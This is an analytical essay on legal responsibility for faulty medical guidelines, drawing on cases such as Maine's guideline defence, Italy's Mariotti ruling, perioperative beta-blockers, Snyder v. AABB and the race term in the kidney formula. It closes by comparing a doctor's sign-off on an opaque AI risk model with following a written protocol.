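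American judges have also treated guidelines as evidence that the other side can contradict. *A Bridge Too Far* (Stewart and Peck, 2025) describes *Adams* (2014), in which a laboratory relied on guidelines from two professional associations. A federal appeals court refused to let the guidelines defeat the testimony of the patient's expert, because the associations had written them to limit when courts could find their members negligent. In *Yi*, a New York case about a doctor's licence, an appeal court wrote in 2024 that guidelines "do not define a standard of care as to medical negligence". The court still took notice of them and, on one reading, gave them considerable weight against the doctor. The state's highest court affirmed the decision in May 2025.

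Juries can be harder to persuade than judges. *In Defense of Using Medical Practice Guidelines Defensively* (Hall, 2026) cites a trial in which the jury rejected several national guidelines that advised caution in using a blood test for prostate cancer. A doctor who hears about such a case may well order the test next time, whatever the guidelines recommend.

### Maine's unused defence

Tests that a doctor orders mainly to protect himself from a lawsuit are called *defensive medicine*, and in the 1980s American politicians blamed them for part of the rising cost of health care. GAO's *Medical Malpractice* (1993), a report by the US Congress's auditors, gives the example of a study of 1,500 skull X-rays, which found that X-raying only patients with certain symptoms would have avoided 435 of the X-rays but missed one fracture. A doctor who orders every X-ray will never have to explain that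 missed fracture, so to persuade him to order fewer, someone has to promise that he won't be liable for it.

In 1990 Maine's legislature tried to protect doctors who followed guidelines. Committees on which doctors held about two thirds of the seats chose or wrote guidelines for anaesthesia, emergency medicine, obstetrics and gynaecology, and later radiology. The state then adopted these as law from 1 January 1992. A doctor who had joined the project and was sued could plead that he had followed the guideline, and could use it to establish the standard of care without calling an expert. A patient could not use a departure from the guideline against the doctor unless the doctor had raised the guideline first.

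The project could go ahead only if at least half the doctors in each of the four specialties joined, and a majority of those eligible did. Cardiologists declined to take part. Some doctors who stayed out told the GAO they did not believe the guidelines would protect them, and a leading malpractice insurer in the state expressed the same doubt in a letter to its customers.

The doubters' view was never tested. Supporters let the project lapse after eight years because no doctor had used the defence in court, according to one participant quoted by Stewart and Peck. The Maine Legislature's *Application to professional negligence claims* records the repeal.

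The simplest explanation is that the guidelines covered very little. The GAO counts 20 but lists 19. Two of these were for emergency medicine, one on neck X-rays and one on moving patients between hospitals. All the guidelines together may have covered only one or two per cent of medical practice in the state. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 malpractice cases reached trial in those eight years and that each had a 2 per cent chance of falling under a guideline. The chance that none did would be 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36 per cent, so even a perfect defence could easily have gone unused.

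Defence lawyers also had reasons to avoid using the new law. No appeal court had ruled on it, so a lawyer who relied on it might have made his client the test case. Lawyers also usually want the jury to see a thoughtful doctor who did his best for this patient, and a doctor who points to a checklist gives a different impression.

The defence may have stopped some claims before trial, where nobody could count its effect. In Maine, a malpractice claim first goes to a screening panel, and a text from the Maine Legislature lists compliance with the project's guidelines among the few defences that panels could consider. If a panel unanimously found against the patient, the jury could hear about the finding. Lawyers told the GAO in 1993 that they expected the guidelines to matter most at this stage, by discouraging patients from going to trial. A patient's lawyer who saw that the doctor had plainly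 followed the guideline might also have turned the case down at the start.

We therefore can't tell from the empty record whether the defence would have succeeded, or whether doctors ordered fewer unnecessary X-rays because they had it. The record does suggest that such a law needs guidelines for the decisions that patients sue over. Minnesota and Florida appear never to have issued any guidelines under their own schemes, and Vermont seems to have abandoned its project.

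### A shield without a sword

A more recent American proposal gives guidelines a smaller role but could apply to all of medicine. In May 2024, the members of the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, approved a *restatement* of medical malpractice law. The institute's restatements set out the law made by state courts as a series of rules. A restatement has no force until a court adopts it, but courts often do.

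Section 5 of the restatement changes the general standard. American courts traditionally judged doctors by what doctors customarily did, and a Connecticut appeal court still used such wording in 2012 (Peters, 2024). Section 5 instead requires the care, skill and knowledge that similar providers would regard as competent in similar circumstances. Suppose four out of five doctors skip a kidney test before prescribing a certain drug, although nearly all agree that a competent doctor would run it. A doctor who skips the test meets the customary standard but fails the new one.

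*A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (Aaron, Robertson and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a shift towards reasonable care, under which juries can sometimes override custom. Hall, one of the restatement's three main drafters, stresses that jurors may not replace the profession's view of competence with their own, though they may find that doctors commonly do less than doctors themselves consider competent.

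Under section 6(b), evidence that a doctor complied with a "relevant and authoritative" guideline may rebut the patient's claim. It may also be enough for a jury to find that he met an acceptable standard, without the expert testimony he would normally need.

Hall illustrates the section with breast screening. Following an official US task force's guideline, a doctor tells a low-risk patient that she doesn't need a mammogram every year. Twenty months after her last mammogram, she learns that she has advanced cancer. She sues, and her expert testifies that yearly screening is better and would have caught the cancer earlier. The doctor can put his case to the jury using the guideline, without calling an expert. But if the patient has no expert and relies on the American Cancer Society's recommendation of yearly screening, her claim fails before it reaches the jury.

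Stewart and Peck, who took part in the institute's discussions and usually represent patients, object that this lets doctors use guidelines to defend themselves but doesn't let patients use the same guidelines against them. They call section 6(b) a *safe harbour*, a legal rule that protects anyone who complied with a stated standard. They also argue that many guidelines conflict with one another or serve their authors' interests, and that a lawyer can't cross-examine a document. They write that no court has ever given guidelines a different status depending on which side presents them. The drafters concede that the section has only limited support in earlier cases.

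Hall replies that the difference follows from what each side has to prove. If there are three acceptable ways to treat a condition, a doctor can show that he was not negligent by showing that he used one of them, but a patient can't prove negligence just by showing that the doctor did not use a particular one, because he may have used another. Hall points out that courts treat drug labels the same way, since following the approved instructions is good evidence of proper care, but doctors often have sound reasons to prescribe a drug for an unapproved use. He also denies that section 6(b) is a safe harbour, because the guideline is not conclusive and the patient's experts can still attack it. As for bias, he thinks an expert picked by one side's lawyer is no more reliable than a committee.

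His argument is convincing where several approaches are acceptable, as with breast screening, but weaker where only one is. If every relevant body recommends the same blood test before a dangerous drug, a doctor who skipped it has very probably given substandard care, but the patient must still pay an expert to confirm it. That cost matters because lawyers may spend thousands of dollars just deciding whether to take a malpractice case. Doctors may not save much either, because according to the restatement's own commentary, someone will usually have to testify about whether the guideline is authoritative, how it applies to the case and whether the doctor complied with it.

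The two sides also disagree about the best precedent. In *Arpin* (2008), a trial judge accepted an expert's view that a supervising doctor must personally examine every patient a trainee has examined. The federal appeals court rejected this view because the payment rules for Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, do not require it. Hall considers this close to section 6(b). Stewart and Peck call it a passing comment, since the court upheld the finding of negligence on another ground.

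Courts have begun to cite the restatement, but the citations reported so far concern other sections. In March 2026, the US Supreme Court cited it in *Chiles v. Salazar*, which The ALI Adviser's *Torts* describes as a case about free speech and Colorado's law on conversion therapy. The Charted Defense, a podcast about malpractice, reports that the Texas Supreme Court cited section 5(a) in 2024 and section 15, on liability for other people's acts, in 2025. A court can cite a restatement without adopting it. Aaron and colleagues expect states to adopt its recommendations at different times and to different degrees, and they expect many courts to keep relying heavily on prevailing practice for now.

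### Italy and the suitable guideline

In Italy, a doctor whose patient dies can be prosecuted for manslaughter as well as sued for compensation, and criminal law there ordinarily punishes fault of any degree. Italian lawmakers, like Maine's before them, worried that fear was driving doctors towards defensive medicine. In *The Italian Supreme Court Joint Sections set forth the interpretative underpinnings*, Rinaldi (2020) describes their two attempts to protect doctors who follow guidelines.

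The Balduzzi law of 2012 removed criminal liability for slight fault if the doctor had complied with guidelines and good practice. A doctor can comply and still be at fault. Rinaldi gives the example of a doctor who prescribes a recommended drug to a patient who is allergic to it. Under the law, his punishment would depend on how obvious the allergy was. His fault would be gross if the allergy was written in red on the front of her file, but if the only hint was a line in an old letter, it would probably be slight and he would not be punished.

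The Gelli-Bianco law of 2017 repealed this rule and added article 590-sexies to the criminal code. The article sets three conditions for protection. The harm must result from *imperizia*, or lack of professional skill, which Italian lawyers distinguish from carelessness and recklessness. The doctor must have followed guidelines issued under the law's official procedure or, if there are none, good clinical practice. The recommendations must also have suited the particular case. The article no longer mentions slight or gross fault.

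Within months, two panels of Italy's Supreme Court had read the article in nearly opposite ways. In April 2017, one held that it protects only doctors who chose a suitable guideline and properly adapted it to the patient. On that reading the article adds almost no protection, because a doctor who has done all that is hardly at fault. In October, another panel held that it protects a doctor who chose a suitable guideline, however badly the doctor then carried it out, so a surgeon who botched a recommended operation through gross incompetence would go unpunished.

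The court's joint sections, whose rulings bind the separate panels, settled the conflict in the *Mariotti* judgment, published in February 2018. They brought back the distinction between slight and gross fault, although the legislature had removed it from the text. Their ruling comes to this:

| Cause of the harm | Slight fault | Gross fault |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness or recklessness | Punishable | Punishable |
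| Lack of skill where no guideline or good practice covers the case | Punishable | Punishable |
| Lack of skill in choosing a guideline, so that it does not suit the case | Punishable | Punishable |
| Lack of skill in carrying out a suitable guideline | Not punishable | Punishable |

Suppose a patient dies after a surgeon removes her gallbladder by following the guideline for keyhole surgery. The guideline protects him only if keyhole surgery was right for her, he adapted the recommendations as her condition changed, and he then made a slight technical error. A court judges whether the error was slight by considering how risky and difficult the operation was. The guideline does not protect him if scars from earlier operations made keyhole surgery unsuitable for her. It also does not protect him if he carelessly forgot to ask whether she was taking an anticoagulant, because it covers only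 surgical technique. If she had a rare condition that neither guidelines nor good practice covers, even a slight error of skill is punishable, because he has nothing to comply with.

The surgeon therefore can't rely on the guideline until he has judged whether it fits the patient, and the law does not excuse even a slight error in that judgement. *Mariotti* is harsher here than the 2012 law, which excused a slight failure to notice that a guideline was unsuitable. Prosecutors still have to show some fault, so a surgeon who could not have known about the scars is not guilty. But if he could have found out and slightly misjudged the matter, following an official guideline to the letter does not protect him. The law protects him much more against mistakes in performing the operation than against mistakes in deciding whether to follow the guideline.

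Protection also depends on how the court classifies the mistake. A surgeon who cuts the wrong duct may have lacked skill or may not have looked carefully enough, and a slight fault is punishable only in the second case. Mattheudakis (2020), in *Recientes tendencias en la reforma de la responsabilidad penal culposa en Italia*, warns that so many conditions may defeat the purpose of the reform, which was to prosecute fewer doctors. A doctor who wants to know in advance whether the guideline will protect him has to predict how a judge would classify a possible error.

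## Who answers when the rule itself is wrong?

A lawsuit over a faulty guideline usually focuses on what the doctor did and seldom involves the people who wrote the guideline. Yet they may have been better placed than any doctor to find the fault, and only they could correct it for everyone. The same is true of people who set safety standards for blood or devise the formulas that laboratories use. When one of these rules harms patients, we can ask who could have known, who could have changed the rule, who took the blame and who repaired the damage, and these are often different people.

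### A heart drug before surgery

Beta-blockers slow the heart and lower blood pressure. Surgery puts the heart under stress, so doctors had reason to hope that a short course of these drugs, started shortly beforehand, would prevent heart attacks and save lives. In its 2009 guidelines, the European Society of Cardiology recommended such a course for patients with ischaemic heart disease (a poor blood supply to the heart muscle) who were having high-risk surgery. It gave the recommendation its strongest grade, class I, which is supposed to mean that evidence or general agreement supports the treatment.

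Cole and Francis (2014), in *Perioperative β blockade*, describe how that support collapsed. It came mainly from two trials in a Dutch series called DECREASE, which lost their credibility in 2011 because of research misconduct. In 2013 the two doctors published a meta-analysis that pooled the results of earlier trials without the DECREASE data, and found that starting the drug before surgery increased deaths. The Society nevertheless kept the recommendation at class I until 31 July 2014.

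The meta-analysis covered nine trials with 10,529 patients, 291 of whom died (Cole and Francis later gave the number of trials as 11). Patients who started a beta-blocker were 27 per cent more likely to die within about a month of surgery (risk ratio 1.27, confidence interval 1.01 to 1.60). The true increase could be close to nothing or more than half, and one large trial dominated the result. The drug did prevent heart attacks, as the guideline committee had hoped, so a doctor who looked only at heart attacks would have thought the treatment was working. But it also caused more strokes and episodes of low blood pressure.

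If 25 in every 1,000 of these patients would die without the drug, an increase of 27 per cent means about 7 more deaths per 1,000. Cochrane's *Influence of beta-blockers on perioperative adverse events*, a 2018 review of trials published up to June 2013, gives a similar figure for surgery other than heart surgery, with one extra death for every 167 patients, or 6 per 1,000. The two reviews probably drew on many of the same trials, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. Cochrane rated the evidence on deaths as low quality and wanted more before drawing a definite conclusion.

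Estimates of how many people died across Europe are even less certain, because they depend on how many patients received the drug because of the guideline, and they carry over all the uncertainty in the risk ratio. If 100,000 patients with the same 2.5 per cent risk took the drug, the confidence interval would run from 25 extra deaths to 1,500.

### Why the doctors could not see it

A surgical team had almost no chance of noticing the extra deaths. A hospital that operates on 200 such patients a year would expect 5 deaths without the drug and 6 or 7 with it, but the number varies by about 2 from year to year by chance. Extra deaths grow in proportion to the number of patients, while chance variation grows only with the square root of that number, so the harm stands out only when somebody looks at many hospitals together.

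| Patients given the drug | Expected deaths without it | Extra deaths it causes | Typical variation by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5 | 1 or 2 | 2 |
| 2,000 | 50 | 14 | 7 |
| 20,000 | 500 | 135 | 22 |

Even someone with records for 20,000 patients would need to know how many deaths to expect without the drug, so it took randomised trials to answer the question. Doctors had to rely on the guideline committee to follow those trials, so most of the responsibility for the error lies with the people who produced and used the research. Each one's share of that responsibility changed over the five years.

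Before 2011, whoever committed the misconduct was mainly at fault. The committee relied on published trials much as doctors relied on the committee. But because the DECREASE results on deaths differed sharply from those of the other trials, the committee still has to explain how it weighed any conflicting evidence it had in 2009. Doctors who followed the recommendation before 2011 bear little responsibility.

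From 2011, the Society no longer had a good reason to call the treatment beneficial. Nobody had yet pooled the remaining trials and found harm, but a guideline body doesn't need proof of harm to withdraw a recommendation that has lost its main evidence. The Society could have lowered the grade or published a warning while it reviewed the question. Doctors who heard about the misconduct had a reason to doubt the advice, but most doctors would have taken a current class I recommendation as a sign that someone had already checked the evidence.

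The delay became much harder to defend after the meta-analysis appeared in 2013. The Society could fairly have pointed out that the confidence interval only just excluded no effect. That is a reason to doubt the size of the harm, but it isn't evidence that the treatment is beneficial, which is what class I means. The meta-analysis recommended that guideline bodies withdraw the advice immediately and not let arguments about blame delay them.

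Cole and Francis call for changes that would let guideline experts amend a recommendation quickly when needed. If experts can act only when a new edition is due, nobody is responsible for fixing a fault found between editions. Some caution about issuing a warning was still reasonable. Long-term beta-blockers are a proven treatment for heart failure, and a badly worded warning might have led some patients with heart failure to stop taking them. A careful writer could have addressed that risk in a sentence or two.

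Other researchers found the error and the Society eventually changed the rule, but it is hard to see how anyone could compensate the patients. If the 27 per cent figure is right, for every 127 patients who died after starting the drug, the drug killed 27 and the other 100 would have died anyway. Nobody can tell which deaths the drug caused, so a family that has to show that it more probably than not caused a death can show only a probability of about 21 per cent, and all 127 families would lose.

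### The test that blood banks did not use

A New Jersey patient faced a similar problem of proof but won his case against the organisation that had written the rules. In August 1984, William Snyder had open-heart surgery and received platelets, a component of blood, from a donor with HIV. He later developed AIDS. The local blood centre that had supplied the platelets was a member of the American Association of Blood Banks (AABB), a private non-profit body that set standards for its members and inspected them every year. The other defendants settled or obtained dismissals, leaving only the AABB.

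Blood banks had no test for HIV until March 1985, but they could have used a *surrogate test*, which detects something that often accompanies a disease. The New Jersey Supreme Court's *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1996) describes a meeting in January 1983 at which scientists from the Centers for Disease Control proposed testing donors for antibodies to hepatitis B, an infection common in the same groups as AIDS. The scientists estimated that 79 per cent of gay and bisexual men would test positive, compared with 5 per cent of other men.

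Suppose these percentages apply and 100 of every 10,000 donors are in a high-risk group. The test would exclude 79 of the 100, along with 495 of the other 9,900. It would keep out most of the blood most likely to carry the virus, but about six in seven rejected donors would not be in the high-risk group, and somebody would have to explain the result to them.

The association opposed the test as too costly and likely to waste too much blood. Its representative at the meeting, Joseph Bove, also said he was not convinced that blood could transmit AIDS. A month earlier, he had written in an internal memo that his best guess at the cause was an infectious agent spread by blood and blood products. In a report that January, he wrote that "the most we can do in this situation is buy time". The association kept recommending against the test, although a few blood banks, including Stanford University's,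 began surrogate testing.

At trial in 1994, the jury found the association negligent for not recommending surrogate testing. The New Jersey Superior Court Appellate Division's *Snyder v. American Ass'n of Blood Banks* (1995) describes the evidence linking that failure to Snyder's infection. Blood centre officials testified that they would have used the test if the association had recommended it. The donor tested positive for the hepatitis antibody in 1994, and Snyder's experts concluded that he would probably have tested positive ten years earlier, though the association's experts disagreed.

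The law also made Snyder's case easier to prove. He had to show that the association's negligence had appreciably increased his risk and that the increase was a substantial factor in his infection. He could win even if he might have caught the virus anyway. Families of patients who died after taking beta-blockers might have a better chance under this kind of rule, but a court would first have to accept that a 21 per cent probability is substantial.

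The jury set the damages at $1 million for Snyder and $350,000 for his wife, and put the association's share at 30 per cent, or $405,000. The association was liable for writing the rule, but not for the whole loss, because the jury could treat its advice as one cause among several.

### Two courts, one association

On appeal, the association argued that it owed Snyder no duty of care, since it had never handled the blood and had no dealings with him. The New Jersey Supreme Court rejected this argument, partly because the harm was foreseeable. By early 1984, the association knew that blood could probably transmit a fatal disease, and the judges held that harm has to be foreseeable, not proven, for a duty to exist.

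Their other reason was that the association had encouraged people to rely on it. It had assured the public that blood banks were taking every precaution. The blood centre had only a part-time medical director, and its executive director called the association's standards "basically the Bible of the blood center". New Jersey's health department accepted the association's inspections in place of its own. Surgical patients can't check the blood themselves, so they depend on whoever sets the rules for the people who check it.

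The association also argued that nobody should be liable for taking the wrong side in a scientific debate. The judges replied that they were not punishing it for that. They objected to associations that "stubbornly reject persuasive evidence" and prolong the debate without good reason. They also noted that the association had discussed its public image and possible legal liability in closed meetings, and that its members had a financial interest in the result.

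Three years later, a California court reached the opposite conclusion about the same organisation. A baby had heart surgery in San Diego in December 1984 and caught HIV from the blood he received. His lawyers argued that the association should have recommended surrogate testing, asking donors directly whether they belonged to a high-risk group, and donations from patients' own families and friends. In *N.N.V. v. American Assn. of Blood Banks* (1999), the California Court of Appeal upheld a ruling that the association owed him no duty to adopt these measures, so that part of his case never went to trial.

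The judges disagreed with the New Jersey court about what the association had to foresee. In their view, it had to be able to foresee both that blood could carry HIV and that the recommendations it had not made would have reduced the danger. A study in San Francisco had found high rates of hepatitis antibodies in areas with many Chinese residents and little AIDS. Some experts feared that people who suspected they had AIDS would give blood just to get tested. One estimated that the test would have prevented about 21 per cent of cases.

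The evidence that the San Diego blood bank relied on the association's advice was also weaker, because the bank already accepted donations from patients' families against that advice. There was no evidence that the test or a direct question would have excluded this donor. On those facts, the child might have lost even in New Jersey.

The Californian judges asked the better question, because a body that writes rules can be at fault only for choosing badly among measures that might have helped. But they perhaps answered it too quickly, since if a test might prevent a fifth of the infections with a fatal disease, a jury should arguably decide whether rejecting it was reasonable.

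The association had helped to prevent a consensus, which also weakens their view that an association should not be liable for choosing between competing scientific opinions when experts have reached no consensus and it has not acted fraudulently or in bad faith. Witnesses in the New Jersey case described federal regulators who largely deferred to the association, so the regulators' agreement with it was not fully independent. However, one of Snyder's own experts accepted that no other country required surrogate testing either, and the association can hardly have persuaded every other country.

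A third judge in California, Amos, agreed that the child had no claim on these facts but worried that the majority's reasoning suggested the association never owed patients a duty, whatever it did. He thought a body with so much control over its members should owe a duty to patients.

### Would anyone still write the rules?

Both courts had to consider whether people would keep writing standards if they might have to pay for mistakes. Heidt (2010) argues in *Damned for Their Judgment* that liability threatens a useful public service. His main example is the National Spa and Pool Institute, an American trade association that published suggested dimensions for swimming pools. Shallow pools are more dangerous for divers, while deep ones make drowning more likely, so one jury may decide that the recommended depth was too small after a diver is injured, and the next may decide that it was too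 great after a child drowns.

In one case, a Washington court upheld an award of $11 million, of which the institute had to pay $6.6 million. The institute filed for bankruptcy, but it emerged in 2004 under a new name and created a separate organisation to continue developing standards. Its history shows that liability can bankrupt a standard-setting body, but not that it discourages people from writing standards.

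In her dissent in the New Jersey case, Justice Garibaldi argued that liability might discourage experts from volunteering for the committees that write standards. Most of the benefit of a good standard goes to the public, but under ordinary negligence law the association pays for a bad one. She accepted that the blood-bank association owed patients a duty, but thought it should be liable only if it had acted in bad faith, because it was doing work the government would otherwise have had to do.

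Government bodies already have stronger protection. Garibaldi describes a former soldier who caught HIV from a transfusion at a military hospital in December 1983. He sued the United States for adopting screening standards that did not include surrogate testing, and a federal court ruled against him because the law protects such policy decisions from lawsuits. The soldier was in much the same position as Snyder, who recovered $405,000 from a private association. The New Jersey majority thought this difference fair because public agencies must let people attend their meetings, read their records and challenge their decisions, and the association did not have to.

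Filkins (2000), in *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks*, suggests that some decisions by non-profit medical associations may deserve protection even if no government formally asked for them. Garibaldi's good-faith test seems a sensible way to provide it. The test would protect committee members who honestly misjudge a difficult trade-off, but still hold them responsible for telling the public one thing and each other another. Bove's memos might have counted against the association under this test too. Garibaldi wanted a new trial to decide the question, but the majority refused, partly because the association had never asked for one.

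The threat of liability may also make people slower to correct a rule. The California Court of Appeal pointed out that an association that adopts a new standard seems to admit that the old one was wrong, and patients' lawyers could use this against it. This gives a guideline body a reason to wait, when patients after 2011 needed a quick correction. Courts could reduce the problem by refusing to treat a correction as an admission of fault. They could also be more forgiving of an honest mistake in writing a rule than of keeping the rule after its evidence has been discredited.

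### A number in the kidney formula

The source of the trouble with one formula for estimating kidney function was visible from the start, whereas the faults in the beta-blocker advice and the blood-bank policy became clear as evidence accumulated. Doctors usually estimate kidney function from a blood test. A formula that American laboratories widely used multiplied the estimate by 1.159 if the patient was Black, because Black participants in the research behind it had, on average, better kidney function than other people with the same blood test result.

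In the United States, patients can start to build up waiting time for a kidney transplant once their estimate falls to 20. For a patient whose estimate would otherwise be 18, the formula gives

18 × 1.159 = 20.9,

so a Black patient with that blood result does not yet qualify, while a white patient of the same age and sex does. The Black patient has to wait until the unadjusted figure falls to 20 / 1.159, or about 17.3. If kidney function falls by 2 points a year, an invented but simple rate, that takes about 16 months longer than it would without the race term. Waiting time helps to decide who gets the next kidney, so the delay can follow a patient for years.

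A kidney specialist would probably not notice anything wrong. She would see an estimate of 20.9, correctly compare it with 20 and tell the patient to come back in a few months. To find the problem, she would have to compare two patients with the same blood result, recalculate both estimates and ask why one of them was already on the list. A second opinion would not help her patient, because the second doctor would probably use the same formula.

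The people who designed the system had less excuse, because anyone who read the formula could see the race term. But nobody was required to look at the formula and the threshold together. The people who developed the formula could say they had only made its predictions as accurate as possible on average, and had not decided who should get a kidney. The people who set the threshold could say they had used the standard estimate and treated patients with the same number alike. Somebody still had to be responsible for the combined effect of the formula and the threshold.

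From 2023, the US transplant authorities restored waiting time that Black patients had lost because of the race term. A doctor could not have done this for her own patients, since the national system controls the waiting list. The authorities could do it because the error was the same for everyone and they could use old blood results to work out when each patient would have qualified. No remedy this good was possible after the beta-blocker recommendation, because no one can tell from the records whose death the drug caused.

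Even so, restoring waiting time can't help a patient who died on the list. It also doesn't increase the supply of kidneys, so when one patient moves up, others move down. Those patients may be disappointed, but they had been ahead partly because of the error.

### Watching a rule after it takes effect

A shared rule can make fewer mistakes than individual doctors and still treat some patients worse, because its mistakes may all fall on the same kind of patient, who will get the same wrong answer at every hospital. Doctors' mistakes have many causes and affect many kinds of patient. But somebody who finds the cause of the rule's mistakes can remove them all with one change, whereas improving the judgement of 100 doctors means persuading each of them.

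The duty to revise a faulty rule must therefore include looking for errors that its users can't see. A guideline committee can do this without rereading every study each month if it keeps a list of the trials behind each recommendation. When a trial turns out to be unreliable, the committee then knows the same day which advice to reconsider. It can give most attention to recommendations that rest on one or two trials and affect many patients. By those criteria, the advice on beta-blockers would have been a high priority.

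Someone also needs the power to suspend a recommendation between editions. A temporary warning will sometimes prove unnecessary, and doctors may lose patience with a committee that keeps changing its mind. These problems are usually small compared with leaving dangerous advice in force for three years. The committee can say that it has withdrawn its support for a treatment because the evidence for it is gone, without claiming to know that the treatment is harmful.

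Hospitals have a similar duty for the rules they adopt. In 2011, they could have stopped putting patients on beta-blockers before surgery without waiting for the Society, because its guideline was advisory. They also have to find every copy of a rule they withdraw. If 300 hospitals have built a recommendation into their software and 95 per cent of them remove it within a year, 15 hospitals are still using it after the author has corrected it, and their doctors may not know about the correction.

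Finally, patients should hear about the error if knowing would help them. Once blood banks could test for HIV, they began to trace the earlier donations of anyone who tested positive. Snyder's blood centre identified the donor in 1986 and told the hospital, which told Snyder's doctor, and Snyder learned of it in 1987. This took far too long, but it was possible because each unit had a number linking the donor to the patient. A hospital that recorded which version of a protocol it used for each patient could likewise find and tell those affected if the protocol turned out to be wrong.

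## How does signing off an opaque AI output differ from following a written rule?

A doctor who signs off the output of a model trained on hospital records might be in a very different position from one who follows a written protocol. When a protocol harms a patient, somebody can usually find the line that caused the harm and ask who wrote it, but the model has no such line. We can find out how different the two positions are by keeping the patient the same and changing only the source of the advice.

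### One patient, sent home three times

In a hypothetical case, a man of 68 comes to an emergency department at 10 p.m. with a fever and a urinary infection. He has early sepsis, in which the body's reaction to an infection starts to damage its own organs. Sepsis usually makes the heart race, but he takes a beta-blocker, which slows it, so his pulse is a normal 88. The hospital's risk assessment system classes him as low risk. The doctor sends him home with antibiotics, and by morning he is in intensive care.

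Suppose first that the system is a written protocol. It tells doctors to send home a patient with an infection if his pulse is below 90 and his breathing and blood pressure are normal, unless one of five exclusions applies. Taking a beta-blocker, which can slow the pulse, is not one of them. The doctor can read the protocol, and if she realizes that the tablets on the patient's drug chart may be lowering his pulse, she knows that an exclusion is missing. Any doctor or pharmacist could have pointed this out before the protocol came into force. The committee that wrote the protocol left the exclusion out and can add it in one sentence.

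Now suppose the hospital uses a point score, and doctors send home anyone with fewer than 4 points. This man has 3, none of them for his pulse. A pulse above 110 would have added 2, so the doctor can work out that without the tablets he might well have scored 5. The score sheet doesn't show that the statisticians who set the points had data on very few people taking beta-blockers, but an outsider who read their published method could have asked about it. The statisticians can recalculate the points, and the hospital can lower its cutoff in the meantime.

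In the third version, a model trained on 200,000 old records processes the man's file and reports a 2 per cent risk of sepsis, well below the hospital's cutoff of 5 per cent. The records were misleading because doctors had always worried about heart patients and treated their infections early. Few of those patients developed sepsis, so the model counts beta-blockers as a sign of low risk. Nobody wrote this error in, but the company chose the records and the hospital chose the model. Either could have found the error by comparing the predictions for patients on beta-blockers with what happened to them. The doctor sees only "2 per cent". If the software allows it, she can enter a pulse of 115 and see whether the figure rises, but she still won't know how the tablets affected it, and only the company can retrain the model.

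The drug chart is the same in all three versions, so a doctor who never looks at it is equally careless in each. If she does look, a doctor using the protocol knows that nobody allowed for the beta-blocker, whereas one using the model doesn't know whether the 2 per cent already includes its effect. That gives her only a slightly better excuse for sending him home, because uncertainty about something so important is itself a reason to check him in another way.

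| | Written protocol | Point score | Opaque model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable in advance | Yes | Yes, though not the data behind the points | No, at most a description of the data and tests |
| Stable between cases and versions | Yes, until the committee amends it | Yes, until the statisticians revise it | Only if the company freezes it, and one update can change many results |
| Reasons stated | Sometimes, in the guideline behind it | Shows what counted, but not why | No |
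| Identifiable author | The committee | The statisticians, and whoever set the cutoff | The company for the model, but nobody wrote the particular error |
| Open to public challenge | Yes, if published | Yes, if published | Mainly through test results, if the company releases them |
| Error visible in the single case | Often, to a doctor who knows the drug | Often, by redoing the sum | Rarely |
| Route to correction | Add a sentence | Recalculate the points or move the cutoff | Retrain and retest, or stop using it for some patients |

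Real cases can differ from these typical ones. Publishing a formula doesn't guarantee that its owners will act on criticism, as the UK's liver score showed. A hospital can also keep its protocol secret, and a company can publish thorough tests of a model whose workings nobody can interpret.

### Results that a doctor can check

An opaque process can still produce a result that is easy to check. Suppose a program marks a spot on an X-ray as a hairline fracture. The doctor can't follow how the program found it, but she can look at the spot herself. If she sees the fracture, she can show it to the patient and answer for the diagnosis as fully as if a colleague had pointed it out.

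If the program reports no fracture, the clinician has to search the whole image to check, which is the work the program was supposed to save her. A 2 per cent risk of sepsis is even harder to check, because it is compatible with whatever happens to this patient. A blood test for lactate, which often rises in sepsis, gives her a partial check.

Whether a doctor should order the test depends partly on how long it takes. Suppose that of every 100 patients the model rates as low risk, 2 have sepsis, and one of those 2 is among the 10 who take beta-blockers. If each test takes 15 minutes, testing those 10 takes two and a half hours and may find one case. Testing the other 90 takes more than 22 hours and may also find one. A doctor therefore has more to explain if she skips the test for a patient on a beta-blocker than if she skips it for the others. But if the hospital gives her four minutes per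 patient, the hospital has to explain why she had no time to test anyone in either group.

It is fair to hold a signer responsible for an output she can easily check, however it was produced. When she can't easily check it, her signature shows only that she decided to trust it.

### Does anyone have enough control?

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued in 2004 that learning machines can do harm for which nobody can justly be responsible. His argument has roughly four steps:

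1. People are responsible for a result only if they had enough control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives.
2. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine passes control to the operator by specifying what the machine will do.
3. Nobody can fully specify what a learning machine will do, because its behaviour depends on its training, and sometimes on what it meets in use, and nobody can read off what it has learned.
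4. For some of the harm it does, therefore, neither the manufacturer nor the operator had enough control to be responsible.

A candle illustrates the second step. If people burn down their own house while using a candle normally, they are responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. For the third step, Matthias contrasts neural networks with older "expert systems", which contained explicit rules that people could inspect and correct, as they can with a protocol. A neural network stores what it has learned in a large table of numbers. People can test it with examples, but they can't look up what it contains or, more importantly, what is missing. If it keeps learning while in use, the test results also go out of date. One of his examples is a lift that has adapted to the traffic in its building and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for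 half an hour.

A doctor's sign-off changes the argument because she can refuse to send the patient home, which gives her control over the act. It doesn't give her the knowledge that Matthias also requires. In a footnote about a program that diagnoses lung cancer from microscope images, he considers having an expert verify each output. He dismisses the idea because the program is meant for places without such an expert, and because nobody would need the machine if every one came with an expert.

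This overlooks that checking may take much less work than making the diagnosis. A pathologist in a distant city might not have time to examine every specimen but could look at the few that the program marks as cancerous. That check could catch false alarms, which are the errors that concern Matthias here, because the designers made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms. The pathologist would not catch a cancer that the program had missed.

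The first step may also demand too much knowledge. A doctor who prescribes a drug that kills one patient in 10,000 can't know which patient it will be, but she is still responsible for taking the risk. Matthias anticipates a similar objection. He replies that even if 97 per cent of lifts run close to their best, errors are still possible, so the figure doesn't settle who is responsible for one. He is right that it doesn't make anybody blameworthy for a particular failure. But somebody decided that 97 per cent was good enough and can explain why, so that person can answer for using the machine even though there may be nobody to blame for the error.

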